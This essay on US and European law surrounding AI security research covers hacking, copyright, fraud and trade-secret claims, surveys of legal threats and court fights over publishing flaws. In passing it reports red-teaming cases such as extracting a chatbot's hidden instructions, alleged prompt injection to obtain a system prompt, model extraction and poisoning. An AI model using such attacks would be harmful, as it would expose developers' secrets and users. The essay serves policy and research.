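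Perlmutter also saw no sign that platform owners had used Section 1201 to deter this research. Within months, Microsoft sued Storm-2139 under Section 1201 over stolen keys, and its amended complaint added the evasion of content filters. Both parts of that claim look doubtful on her reasoning, since most trial courts that have considered the question do not treat using a valid login as circumvention, even when the person had no right to it. The defendants were also not researchers. But Microsoft's claim is better evidence of a legal risk than anything the exemption's supporters had in 2024, and they should mention it if they ask for the exemption again.

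### The 2027 exemptions

They may have missed their chance for this round, which began in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on October 28 that it intended to recommend renewing all existing exemptions except the one for medical device repair, which had drawn serious opposition. It grouped the contested renewal and the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments were due on December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

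At least six of the ten classes have nothing to do with AI research. Gayed (2026), writing in an investment newsletter, lists captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two classes on video games in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. If none of the other four covers AI research, supporters of an exemption for it will probably have to wait until 2030, because the deadline for petitions was August 24, 2026.

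The smart television class is still relevant to people who want to disrupt surveillance, because it would let them bypass a set's locks to remove software that recognizes what they are watching. Like Benn Jordan with his license plates, they want the system to stop working on them.

Gayed also quotes the Office confirming that an existing exemption lets American academics break locks, including those on e-books, to compile training data for AI models. The exemption covers only researchers at non-profit institutions and has other limits. Academics have no such exemption for jailbreaking a model, only an opinion that they don't need one. The training-data exemption could also help academics who study poisoning on their own models.

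### False names and false information

Researchers who have checked their plans against the CFAA and Section 1201 can still overlook anti-fraud laws. Xiao and colleagues, for example, planned to test online age checks by having volunteers wear simple disguises and show various ID cards. They took care never to access a system without authorization, but then found that anti-fraud laws were the bigger obstacle.

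Larkfield's student has a defense to wire fraud because she wants neither money nor property, but it is weakened by the Supreme Court's holding that confidential business information can be property. If her invented applicants revealed how Larkfield's software weighs each answer, the company could argue that she had obtained a secret by lying. She could reasonably reply that in 1995 an appeals court rejected a fraud claim against the broadcaster ABC over an undercover investigation of an eye clinic, partly because the only scheme was to expose bad practices.

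It is also unclear whether lying to a machine counts as fraud. If a researcher tells a chatbot that she is a nurse, no person has relied on the lie. Prosecutors took a broad view of deception when they charged the activist Aaron Swartz with wire fraud for downloading academic articles in bulk from the database JSTOR. They treated changes to his computer's network addresses as deception, but the case ended without a verdict.

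Lying on an application for trusted access is probably much riskier than lying to a chatbot. A company employee may read the application and rely on it, and the liar gains access that the company gives only to people it has vetted.

These laws can treat the same act differently. The Copyright Office does not consider it circumvention under Section 1201 to open a new account under a false name after a ban. But doing so could still be unauthorized access under the CFAA, as Power Ventures' continued access to Facebook was, and the false name could support a fraud claim.

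Fake identity documents are riskier still, because federal law restricts making them as well as using them. Xiao and colleagues suggest copying film prop makers by making objects that are convincing only on camera. For example, a card printed on one side might fool an age check on camera but not a bartender. Even this carries some legal risk, because courts disagree about whether a fake has to be convincing to be illegal. For other studies, the researcher can pay the normal price for access and test on an isolated copy that reveals only whether the deception worked.

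The First Amendment offers some help. In an earlier ruling in *Sandvig*, about fictitious job seekers, the court recognized that researchers have an interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities" to websites. But the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and the Justice Department's 2022 policy covers only CFAA charges. The consequences also depend on the researcher. A graduate student on a visa might have to leave the country after a fraud conviction, so she has more reason to be cautious than a tenured professor who is a citizen.

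### Trade secrets and copied models

Researchers who copy a model through its answers could also face a trade secret claim. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The inner workings of a hosted model can easily qualify. But the owner must also show that someone obtained, used or disclosed the secret improperly, for example by theft or misrepresentation. The Act does not treat reverse engineering by itself as improper.

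Extracting a model by asking it questions looks a lot like reverse engineering. The model's owner would reply that its terms forbid this, or that the number of questions makes it improper. A 2020 case gives the second argument some support. An appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of life insurance quotes from the plaintiff's website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a quote there.

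AI companies have mainly brought such claims against competitors. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used prompt injection to obtain the chatbot's system prompt, which OpenEvidence called a trade secret. An academic who wants only to show that extraction works is a less attractive target, particularly if she copies only as much of the model as she needs and publishes the method without the copy. The damages would then be close to zero, whereas releasing a working copy of a commercial model would give the owner a real loss to sue over.

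## How often researchers are threatened, and whether it deters them

A legal threat can stop a study even when the system's owner would lose in court, because few researchers can afford to fight a lawsuit. It is unclear how often this happens. Depending on the survey, between a fifth and half of security researchers have received a legal threat, though owners have sued very few of them. None of the surveys asked specifically about AI systems, so the evidence on AI comes mostly from individual cases.

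### The disclose.io archive

disclose.io's archive, *Research Threats*, goes back to 2000. On July 6, 2026, it listed 75 confirmed incidents, or about three a year. Separate tables hold another 19 entries, including unconfirmed threats, canceled talks and cases in which the researcher probably broke the law. Anyone can suggest an addition. The compilers accept lawyers' letters that led to nothing, and also financial pressure if someone can document it.

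The total is only a rough guide. Missouri's investigation of a journalist, over a report that a state website exposed teachers' personal data, appears twice. Some incidents were not legal threats, such as Chase Bank closing a man's credit card account after he showed the bank a flaw that let him create unlimited reward points. The compilers also side with the researchers, and their entry on the Maltese students blames "imbeciles" at FreeHour.

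The consequences for researchers have varied widely. In Germany, a programmer examining software for a client found a password that opened a database of customer records. He reported the flaw to the software's maker, Modern Solution, and published his findings after the company denied there was one. Police searched his home in September 2021 and took all his work equipment. A court eventually fined him €3,000, although Modern Solution's notice about the breach had called him an "ethical hacker". In contrast, the Boston transit authority later hired the MIT students whose talk it had tried to stop.

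None of the 75 incidents concerns an AI system, even counting any entry that mentions a machine-learning model, a chatbot or a product that depends on one. The closest are an entry from 2015 about surveillance cameras and one from 2010 about a high-speed trading system, and neither mentions AI. None of the 19 entries in the other tables concerns an AI system either.

Zero out of 75 is weak evidence that people who test AI products are rarely threatened, because most of the incidents happened before there were many such products to test. Only seven date from 2023 or later, after chatbots became popular, which is too few to show much. The archive has no incident from 2025, even though Eurostar's dispute with Pen Test Partners took place that year. Owners may have become more tolerant, or volunteers may have stopped updating the list. The archive also isn't designed to record account bans, which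 are the main way AI companies restrict researchers, so the artist whom Midjourney banned repeatedly would probably not qualify.

### Surveys of researchers

The latest figures come from *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), which reports on an online survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Two journalists, one of whom writes as Dissent Doe, ran the survey from December 20, 2025, to January 18, 2026, and advertised it on their own sites and on social media. *Under Pressure* reports that 52% of the researchers and 55% of the journalists surveyed had received a legal threat, either personally or through their employer. It also gives an overall figure of 69%, but this seems to leave out the 26 people who had never received a threat of any kind. Including them lowers the figure to about 53%.

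Of the roughly 59 people who had received one of these threats, 79% had received an informal warning, such as an email or a call, 69% had received a formal demand or letter, and only 8%, or about five people, reported a lawsuit. Most of the 59 consulted a lawyer, and 63% did not retract or change their work. Some of those who backed down did so because their employer did not want to risk a court case.

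Fear of threats had a wider effect than retractions alone, and 44% of respondents said it had affected their work. A researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now."

But that 44% includes fear of criminals. Many respondents investigate criminal gangs, and some had received death threats, so the figure doesn't measure how much system owners deter research. The survey probably also attracted people who had been threatened, because the invitation said it was about threats. The survey closed almost five months before the US government restricted Fable 5, so it can't show whether that episode frightened anyone.

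Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, asked how often security researchers receive legal threats years before Doe and Whittaker, who believed their own survey was the first to measure this. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), the San Diego team invited 1,369 people who had posted to mailing lists about security flaws, and 110 answered. The invitation mentioned "challenges" that researchers face but not the law, so it was less likely to attract people with a legal grievance.

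About half of the respondents had feared legal action at some point, 22% had received legal threats, and two had been defendants in court. The team also asked about five possible reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of time or computing power. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that legal concerns had deterred them as to agree strongly with the average alternative. At least somewhat, 38% agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. One person "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another destroyed their notes.

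These answers should be read with some caution. Only 8% of the people invited took part, and researchers whom legal threats had driven out of the field years earlier would not have been on the mailing lists. Some answers were also inconsistent. A quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action also said that concerns about it had made them avoid a target.

For the other half of the study, four established researchers asked 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test a product. Fifteen companies agreed, and 39 never replied. The two academics among them sent about half of the requests but received 13 of the 15 permissions. Four of the companies that agreed wanted editorial control over what the researchers published.

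The team had trouble finding people to send the requests. Three other researchers agreed to help and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with regularly and that funded some of their projects. Asking for permission is legal, so these two were probably more worried about losing money and goodwill than about a lawsuit. An academic whose laboratory depends on an AI company for funding or free computing could feel the same pressure without receiving a threatening letter.

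A working group of volunteers from companies, government and civil society ran the oldest of the three surveys, though it is often described as the US government's. NTIA had brought the group together, and NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Security Disclosure* reports that the group presented its work in November 2016. The full results are in NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Of 414 researchers, 92% usually reported flaws to the owner or an intermediary, and 60% said the threat of legal action was a reason to hesitate.

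Those two results are compatible because the second question was about researchers' worries, not their actions. The working group concluded that fear was not a barrier in itself but could change how people disclosed a flaw. It also expected its sample to favor people with experience of disclosure. People who had given up reporting flaws had little reason to fill in the form, although 4% of respondents said they did not usually report what they found.

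| Survey | Who answered | Had received a legal threat | Reported effect of fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTIA, 2016 | 414 researchers who volunteered | Not asked | 60% hesitated to report flaws because of possible legal action |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 of 1,369 researchers invited | 22% | 38% had avoided a target because of legal concerns |
| Doe and Whittaker, 2025–26 | 90 researchers and 22 journalists who volunteered | 52% of the researchers | 44% of all respondents said fear of threats, including criminals' threats, had affected their work |

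The later survey advertised its subject and counted threats against a person's employer. Both choices would raise its figure, so the table doesn't show that threats more than doubled between 2017 and 2026. The two older surveys are best read as evidence about the past. They predate *Van Buren*, the Justice Department's 2022 policy and the commercial chatbots that AI researchers now test, so respondents were worrying about a harsher hacking law and different products.

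### Three recent disputes

The Eurostar dispute is the only one of the three that clearly involves AI disruption research. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, it began when a researcher at Pen Test Partners was planning a train trip from London. The firm found that it could get past the safeguards on Eurostar's chatbot and make it reveal its hidden instructions. The firm told City AM that it had not tried to read other customers' conversations.

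After its emails went unanswered for nearly a month, Pen Test Partners contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. The head of security told the firm to use the disclosure program, which it had already done. The remark about blackmail came during the exchanges that followed. SiliconANGLE reports that Ross Donald, who leads the firm's core testing work, objected that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none.

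Eurostar says it encourages responsible disclosure and carefully reviews every report, and that it promptly addressed any issues found in early testing. In the statements City AM quotes, Eurostar does not explain the blackmail remark. The claim of prompt action is also hard to reconcile with an overlooked email, although Eurostar eventually fixed the flaws.

Pen Test Partners published its findings under its own name on December 22, just over six months after the first report, despite the accusation. But the firm breaks into systems for a living and probably knows what counts as blackmail, whereas a student who received the same message might have deleted everything.

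In May 2026 Flux.ai, which makes an AI tool for designing circuit boards, threatened legal action against Adafruit, an electronics seller that publishes many of its hardware designs for anyone to use. *Flux.ai Sends Legal Demand Letter to Adafruit via Fenwick Counsel* reports that Adafruit revealed the demand letter, sent by Flux.ai's lawyers at Fenwick & West, on its blog. The known facts don't show that AI disruption research prompted the threat, so it should not count as suppression of such research unless Adafruit was testing how Flux.ai's AI could fail.

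Microsoft's dispute that same month over unpatched Windows flaws was about ordinary software. The researcher, known as Nightmare Eclipse, had also published code showing how to exploit the flaws. Microsoft complained that the researcher had not followed its coordinated disclosure process.

Microsoft had a real grievance, since anyone could use the code against Windows users before a patch was ready. The archive does not give Nightmare Eclipse's reasons for publishing early. Microsoft could still have avoided alarming other researchers by leaving its Digital Crimes Unit and law enforcement out of its public statement. Its later assurance about legitimate research helped only a little, because Microsoft would presumably decide what counts as legitimate. The archive lists the incident as a confirmed threat, but the evidence shows only that Microsoft made the statement and that people found it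 threatening.

### Why few lawsuits can mean much fear or none

The small number of lawsuits doesn't by itself show whether researchers are afraid, though people who doubt that they are often cite it. Owners may rarely sue because they tolerate research, or because researchers are too frightened to do anything an owner would sue over.

| | Owners sue often | Owners sue rarely |
| --- | --- | --- |
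| Researchers with a lawful study in mind | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Researchers who drop the study out of fear | 900 | 0 |
| Researchers who go ahead | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of those studies that lead to a lawsuit | 10% | 1% |
| Lawsuits | 10 | 10 |

An archive of lawsuits could list ten whether fear had stopped 900 other studies or none. Adding threatening letters to the archive would not show how many studies were stopped, because an AI system's owner has no reason to write to someone who never started one.

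A survey of volunteers might not reveal the difference either. Where owners sue often, many of the 900 may have moved to other work and never see the invitation, though those who do see it may be the most eager to answer. Where owners sue rarely, the ten people in court have the best reason to reply. The surveys could therefore produce similar percentages in both places, or even suggest more fear in the place that has less.

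Even an accurate measure of the risk would not show how many people it deters. A 1% chance of a $100,000 legal bill costs $1,000 on average. A large security firm can treat that as a business expense, but a graduate student can't pay $100,000 and may sensibly drop the study. The German programmer's fine was only €3,000, but he also had to wait nearly a year and a half to get his equipment back.

Researchers also hold back for reasons other than the law. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes an interview study in which researchers limited what they tested and published, some to reduce their legal risk and others to protect third parties or their own reputations. A researcher who withholds a dangerous jailbreak because criminals might use it has not been suppressed. If fear of the CFAA stops someone from overloading a live service,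 the law is working as intended. The surveys had no question about whether the abandoned projects were lawful, so their figures may include some that the law was meant to prevent.

### How much attack research still appears

Researchers had published more than 2,000 papers on adversarial machine learning by 2020 and have published many on jailbreaks since. This is good evidence that legal threats have not silenced the whole field.

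Counts of published papers are weaker evidence about any particular owner. A total doesn't separate attacks on a model running on the researcher's own computer, which an owner can do little about, from attacks on a product that people depend on. If a researcher who is afraid of one company studies another instead, the number of papers stays the same. One respondent to Gamero-Garrido and colleagues described avoiding the products of companies that threaten researchers. If many people do this, the most aggressive owners get the least scrutiny, even while the field keeps growing.

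The team that gave up on Baidu's chatbot Ernie after account suspensions still published a paper, but readers learned less about Ernie than about its competitors. A count of papers would miss this kind of deterrence, and so would surveys limited to legal threats.

Years before the Copyright Office's 2024 decision, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also asked for proof of deterrence. It argued that supporters of an exemption for ordinary security research had shown little evidence of researchers declining to do good-faith software testing. That complaint helped prompt the 2017 study. Asking for some evidence is fair, because anyone who wants fewer rules can claim to be afraid.

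### A study that would measure deterrence

A better study would recruit researchers before they decide whether to go ahead with a project. It could choose them at random from conference authors, doctoral students and people who have reported flaws to AI companies, instead of waiting for volunteers. Each person would confidentially describe the next AI system they hoped to test and how they would test it. Independent lawyers would remove plans that were clearly illegal, so the study would not count sensible caution as a chilling effect.

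The organizers would then randomly divide the remaining projects into two groups. Researchers in one group would get a free lawyer and a fund to pay for their defense if an owner sued. The others would get only their usual support. After 18 months, the organizers would count how many projects in each group had been finished as planned, moved to another target, published anonymously or dropped.

Suppose each group had 200 projects, and researchers finished 75% of those with legal protection but only 60% of the others. The difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points. A lack of legal protection would then have stopped between 6% and 24% of the projects. With 50 projects in each group, the margin would be about 18 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

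The result could still be misleading, because a lawyer might help a project by handling the university's paperwork rather than by reducing fear of the owner. The organizers could check for this by asking everyone why they changed their plans and including reasons unrelated to the law, as the 2017 survey did. They would also need to follow people who left the field, since threats may have affected them most.

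A third group could test the effect of account bans. Its members would get no legal help, but the AI companies would agree not to close their accounts for following the approved plan. If these researchers finished many more projects than the group without support, while the group with lawyers did not, bans would be a bigger obstacle than lawsuits. Some companies might refuse to take part, and those that agreed would probably be the ones researchers feared least, so the study could underestimate how much bans deter research.

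This would be expensive, mainly because of the defense fund. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the other half of the 2017 study with AI companies. Researchers with and without a university post would send 75 companies the same request for permission to test a named product and publish the results. The replies would show how many companies give permission and whether they still give it mostly to university researchers, but they would not measure researchers' fear.

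## Academic freedom and publishing over an owner's objection

The owner of an AI system may object to a researcher publishing her test results even if she broke no law in testing it. Academic freedom helps her, but less than many academics suppose. It protects research and publication mainly against governments and universities, and it doesn't give anyone a right to use someone else's system.

### What academic freedom covers

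Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be "free of constraint" and that academic freedom "shall be respected". The essays in *Mapping Article 13* (eds. Kosta and Müller-Elmau, 2026) range from research security to the language of university teaching, so lawyers are evidently still working out what the article covers. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but not a company that closes a researcher's account.

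Germany's constitution protects research. Andreas Voßkuhle, a former president of the country's Constitutional Court, called the protection very strong in an interview with the University of Freiburg, but courts still weigh it against other constitutional rights, such as property. In Britain, a 1988 education act describes academic freedom as freedom "within the law" to test received wisdom and voice unpopular opinions, so it does not entitle researchers to publish in defiance of an injunction.

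American academics rely on the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that any special constitutional right to academic freedom belongs to the university, not its professors. Most universities promise their faculty freedom to publish, following a 1940 statement by the American Association of University Professors. In practice that promise may matter more than the Constitution. A university can pay for a lawyer for a researcher who has annoyed a company, refuse to discipline her, and turn down contracts that let a sponsor veto her papers.

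Scholars have academic freedom because of their expertise. Humboldt University of Berlin distinguishes scientific statements, which rest on the knowledge of a discipline, from opinions that anyone may express. The artist whom Midjourney banned has free speech but not academic freedom, and log4j also lacks academic freedom.

Academic freedom to publish does not include a right of access to the system being studied. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms, but legislators had to create that right in a specific law. Larkfield's student may publish what she learned on the demonstration site, and her university ought to support her, but being a scholar does not entitle her to get her account back.

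### Four attempts to stop a publication

Courts have rarely decided whether an owner can block a security paper, and apparently never for a paper on an AI model. Four older disputes are the closest guide.

| Dispute | Owner's claim | Ruling | Delay | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording industry and Felten, 2001 | Copyright law and a click-through agreement | Court dismissed the researchers' own suit | About four months | Industry and government gave assurances that the threats would not recur |
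| Boston transit authority and MIT students, 2008 | CFAA | One judge silenced the students for ten days, and another refused to extend the order | Ten days, but the students missed their conference | The authority settled and worked with the students |
| NXP and Radboud University, 2008 | Intellectual property and danger to users | Court refused a ban | None beyond the planned six months | Paper appeared that October |
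| Volkswagen and the Megamos Crypto authors, 2013 | Breach of confidence | Court temporarily banned the key part of the paper | Two years | Paper appeared without one sentence |

The first dispute began in September 2000, when a music-industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, invited the public to test its copy protection. "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them," it wrote, in a letter quoted at the start of EFF's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2001). Edward Felten of Princeton led a team that did so. In April 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America urged him to reconsider publishing, in a letter reproduced in Oppenheim (2001), *RIAA Challenges SDMI Attack*. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, the industry relied partly on a click-through agreement that the team had accepted to enter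 the contest. The letter also went to the workshop's organizer and to Princeton administrators, and the team withdrew its paper.

The researchers then sued for a ruling that they could publish. EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*, an annotated list of the court filings, shows that the industry denied it would ever have sued and that the Justice Department argued the threat was not credible. The team was able to present its work in August, but a judge dismissed the suit in November and the researchers decided not to appeal, so the case set no precedent for later researchers.

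The threat had also silenced Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had received no letter from the industry. He told the court that he had found severe flaws in HDCP, Intel's system for protecting digital video, but would not publish them because he sometimes traveled to the United States. Another group published an attack on HDCP that November, so his silence protected the system for a few months at most.

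AI developers also invite people to attack their models, but require participants to accept terms first. A researcher should check whether those terms let her publish before she enters such a contest. An owner that threatens her may withdraw the threat once she sues if it fears losing in court.

The MIT students had much less time. On August 9, 2008, the day before their talk at the Def Con conference, Judge Douglas Woodlock forbade them to provide information that would materially help anyone defeat the security of Boston's fare cards. The Digital Media Law Project reports that Woodlock considered the talk itself a "transmission" under the CFAA. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, a second judge, George O'Toole, refused to extend the order (Silverglate, 2008, *A legal setback for Charlie*).

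O'Toole relied on a reading of the CFAA, not on the First Amendment. The journalist Dan Kennedy, quoted in *Judge lifts gag order against those MIT students* (adamg, 2008), therefore saw "not much of a victory" for free speech. The transit authority had also put some of the students' documents into the public court record. Even an AI company with a weak claim could stop a talk about a jailbreak by getting a court order the day before. Such an order would do less harm to a researcher who has already posted her paper online.

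NXP's dispute with Radboud University in the Netherlands concerned the MIFARE Classic, the company's contactless chip used in transit cards and building passes around the world. In March 2008 researchers at the university used a cloned card to open a secured university door. The university told the Dutch government the same day and NXP two days later. That weekend the government tightened access to sensitive buildings. The researchers planned to publish in October, but NXP wanted them to wait until 2010. The company sued the university and Bart Jacobs, the professor who led the group. On July 18 a judge in Arnhem refused to ban the paper, and Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) welcomed the ruling as a defense of the freedom to publish.

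Two of the same researchers, Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, were less fortunate in England. With Barış Ege, they had found flaws in Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that lets the car start. They informed the chip's manufacturer, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen heard about the paper only in May 2013. According to Communications of the ACM, the company could sue in England because Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham that February. In June the High Court temporarily banned publication of the chip's secret algorithm.

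Verdult gave his conference talk anyway but left out its technical core. Volkswagen and the researchers settled after two years of litigation. According to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015), the researchers had to remove only one sentence, about a component of the chip's calculations. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) still described the cipher in detail.

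### Why the Dutch and English courts disagreed

Both courts considered Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* explains that the Dutch court wanted convincing proof of a "pressing social need" for a ban, which NXP did not provide. The court attributed any damage to the "production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", according to TechRadar's *TFL responds to Oyster hack ruling*. In England, Justice Birss saw the paper as the source of danger, and he gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars" than to academic free speech, though he acknowledged its value.

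The origin of the information probably mattered more than this difference in outlook. The Radboud team had worked out NXP's cipher by experimenting with cards and readers. The Megamos researchers found their algorithm inside Tango Programmer, a €1,000 product for making car keys. Paying a laboratory to examine the chip would have cost about €50,000. English courts had already accepted that people may reverse engineer a product they have bought, as York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* notes. But Birss inferred that Tango's maker had misappropriated the algorithm and that the researchers should have realized this. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, whose critique barnoldlaw (2013) excerpts at length, were puzzled by how quickly he reached that conclusion.

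NXP wanted to stop the whole paper, while Volkswagen wanted the researchers to leave out the algorithm, which they refused to do. Birss wrote that he would have rejected Volkswagen's request if its purpose had been to save the company embarrassment. He pointed out that the researchers could still announce that an attack existed.

Finally, Radboud had told everyone who needed to know, and the Dutch government did not object to publication in October. The Megamos researchers gave EM nine months, longer than the customary six for hardware, but Volkswagen had less than three months' notice. Birss called the researchers' appeal to responsible disclosure a "self-justification". Carolina and Paterson reply that he overlooked the purpose of a fixed deadline, which is to stop companies from delaying forever. They are right about the custom, but a deadline given to a chip supplier doesn't put pressure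 on a carmaker that hasn't heard of it.

A paper on an AI model could resemble either case. A researcher who learned everything from her own queries, warned the developer and waited before publishing would be in much the same position as the Radboud team. The Dutch court's reasoning would support her, since the company chose to sell a model with weaknesses. If she relied on leaked model weights, or on hidden instructions from a former employee, an English court might order her to remove that material from the paper. The Megamos problem can also recur in the AI supply chain, because a researcher who warns a model's developer has not warned the hospital that uses it.

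When a paper has authors in several countries, an owner can choose where to sue. Bennie Mols, who wrote the article in Communications of the ACM, doubted that Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands. It seems likely that Volkswagen would have lost there, though a Dutch judge would also have asked about Tango Programmer.

Felten believed that Volkswagen was trying to avoid embarrassment, as he thought the recording industry had been. In the comments under Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013), he accepted that the judge had no such motive. If he was right about both, an owner can win a defensible restriction for a bad reason, so a court order does not prove that the owner meant to protect the public.

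### Free speech and its limits in the United States

American courts would probably have been more skeptical of Volkswagen's case. Lawyers call an order that stops publication in advance a prior restraint, and anyone seeking one must meet a very heavy burden of justification. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) that a radio host could broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public issue because he had played no part in recording it. The Megamos researchers could have made a similar argument about Tango Programmer, although the Court left open how its reasoning applies to trade secrets.

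In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment also protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but held that Congress could regulate what it did when run.

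A jailbreak prompt is hard to classify under these rulings because the same English sentence can be both an example in a paper and a working tool. An article explaining why a type of prompt succeeds should get strong protection. A program that generates new jailbreaks for any user looks more like the DVD software. A paper that prints a single working prompt falls between them, and no court seems to have ruled on one.

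The Boston transit authority also argued that a talk about its subway at a hacker conference would incite listeners to break the law at once. Incitement is a poor description of a technical presentation, particularly when the listeners are in Las Vegas, too far from the Boston subway to act immediately. But courts have allowed claims against people who publish instructions in order to help criminals. In 1997 an appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. That decision poses little risk to someone writing for other researchers, but more to Poison Fountain's organizers, who want their readers to damage models.

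The First Amendment does not stop a private company from closing an account or release people from their promises. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue a newspaper that had named him after promising confidentiality. A researcher who signs a bounty program's nondisclosure agreement has therefore given up much of her protection. The right to publish a result also does not include a general right to run the test, although the court in *Sandvig* saw some free-speech interest in testing.

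### What happens after a software flaw becomes public

The judges in these cases had to guess whether publication would help defenders more than attackers. Schneier argued in *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run* (2008) that companies build only the security their customers know to ask for, and that criminals had probably found the MIFARE flaw or soon would. Out-Law reported that NXP saw no useful purpose in publication. Studies of ordinary software partly support both sides.

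Companies patch software flaws faster when the flaws are made public. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues used records from the CERT Coordination Center and another database to compare public flaws with those still secret. At any given moment, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public.

Attackers also work faster once a flaw is disclosed. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers for attacks that had begun before anyone disclosed the flaw. They identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterward, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. That figure includes all attempts, many of them presumably against computers whose owners had already installed a patch. The attacks before disclosure also show that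 some attackers could exploit these flaws without a publication.

In 2015, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared security flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with those disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but did not change their total volume. This favors giving the owner time before publication, but not permanent secrecy.

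Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in 2017 that 15% to 20% of software flaws are independently rediscovered within a year. That same year, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated only 5.7%, using a private collection of more than 200 exploits. Flaws kept for secret use may well be harder to find than those reported to browser makers, which could explain much of the gap.

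If those rates stayed constant, the chance of rediscovery during a six-month delay would be between 3% and 11%. Over two years, the length of the Megamos delay, it would be between 11% and 36%. A short delay is therefore usually safe, but the risk grows with time, although whoever rediscovers the flaw may not be a criminal. The calculation also assumes that nobody hostile already knows about the flaw. Before the Megamos researchers began, Dutch police had told them about cars stolen by unexplained means, and the police suspected electronic devices.

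The MIFARE Classic gives a rough idea of what happens when replacement takes years. By early 2014 the Dutch transit system was blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and fraud was much lower than under the old paper tickets. The new entry gates account for much of that drop, so it doesn't show that publication was harmless, but NXP's worst fears had not come true. Publication had not persuaded everyone to switch either, and in 2024 Teuwen's *MIFARE Classic* still described the cards as widely used.

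### Why AI may be different

When the owner of a hosted AI model adds a working defense, every customer gets it immediately, without replacing a card or installing a patch. This removes one of the main reasons that publishing an attack hurts users of ordinary software, but a working defense is hard to find. Nobody can recall an open model, so a published attack on one may work for as long as people keep their copies.

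Some evidence suggests that examples of attacks help AI companies defend their systems. In a 2024 study called *Rapid Response*, Alwin Peng and colleagues tested defenses that had been given one example of each of several jailbreak strategies. The best defense cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15. But a researcher could have sent the company those examples privately, so the study is a good argument for telling owners about jailbreaks but a weaker one for publishing them.

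Publication helps correct overconfidence in defenses. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and had broken most of them more than 90% of the time. The defenses' developers had mostly reported near-zero success rates for attacks. Customers who relied on those defenses needed to know they could be broken, and the developers had little reason to tell them.

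Attackers can also keep using old papers. The universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in 2026 combined techniques that were already public. In ordinary software, a published attack method usually becomes less useful as people install the patch. Published jailbreak techniques seem to stay useful for much longer, either because developers can't block them or because developers haven't tried hard enough.

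AI also helps attackers use what they read. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known software flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given the public description and 7% without it. The sample was small and the model is now old. Today's models find many flaws unaided, as Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed, so withholding a description probably protects software less than it did in 2024. A written jailbreak is different because a person can copy it without any skill.

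Nobody appears to have measured whether abuse of a commercial model rises after a jailbreak paper comes out. AI companies have records of what people type, so they could count how often a technique appeared in the months before and after its publication, and how often it was used for something harmful. Researchers can't collect these figures without the company's help, so a company that asks a judge to stop a paper on grounds of public danger should have to produce them, at least for earlier papers.

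### Pressure without a lawsuit

Most owners never need to go to court to discourage research. They fund laboratories, lend them models and employ many of the field's authors, and any of these ties can make a researcher more cautious. This dependence is much easier to document than its effect on a particular paper.

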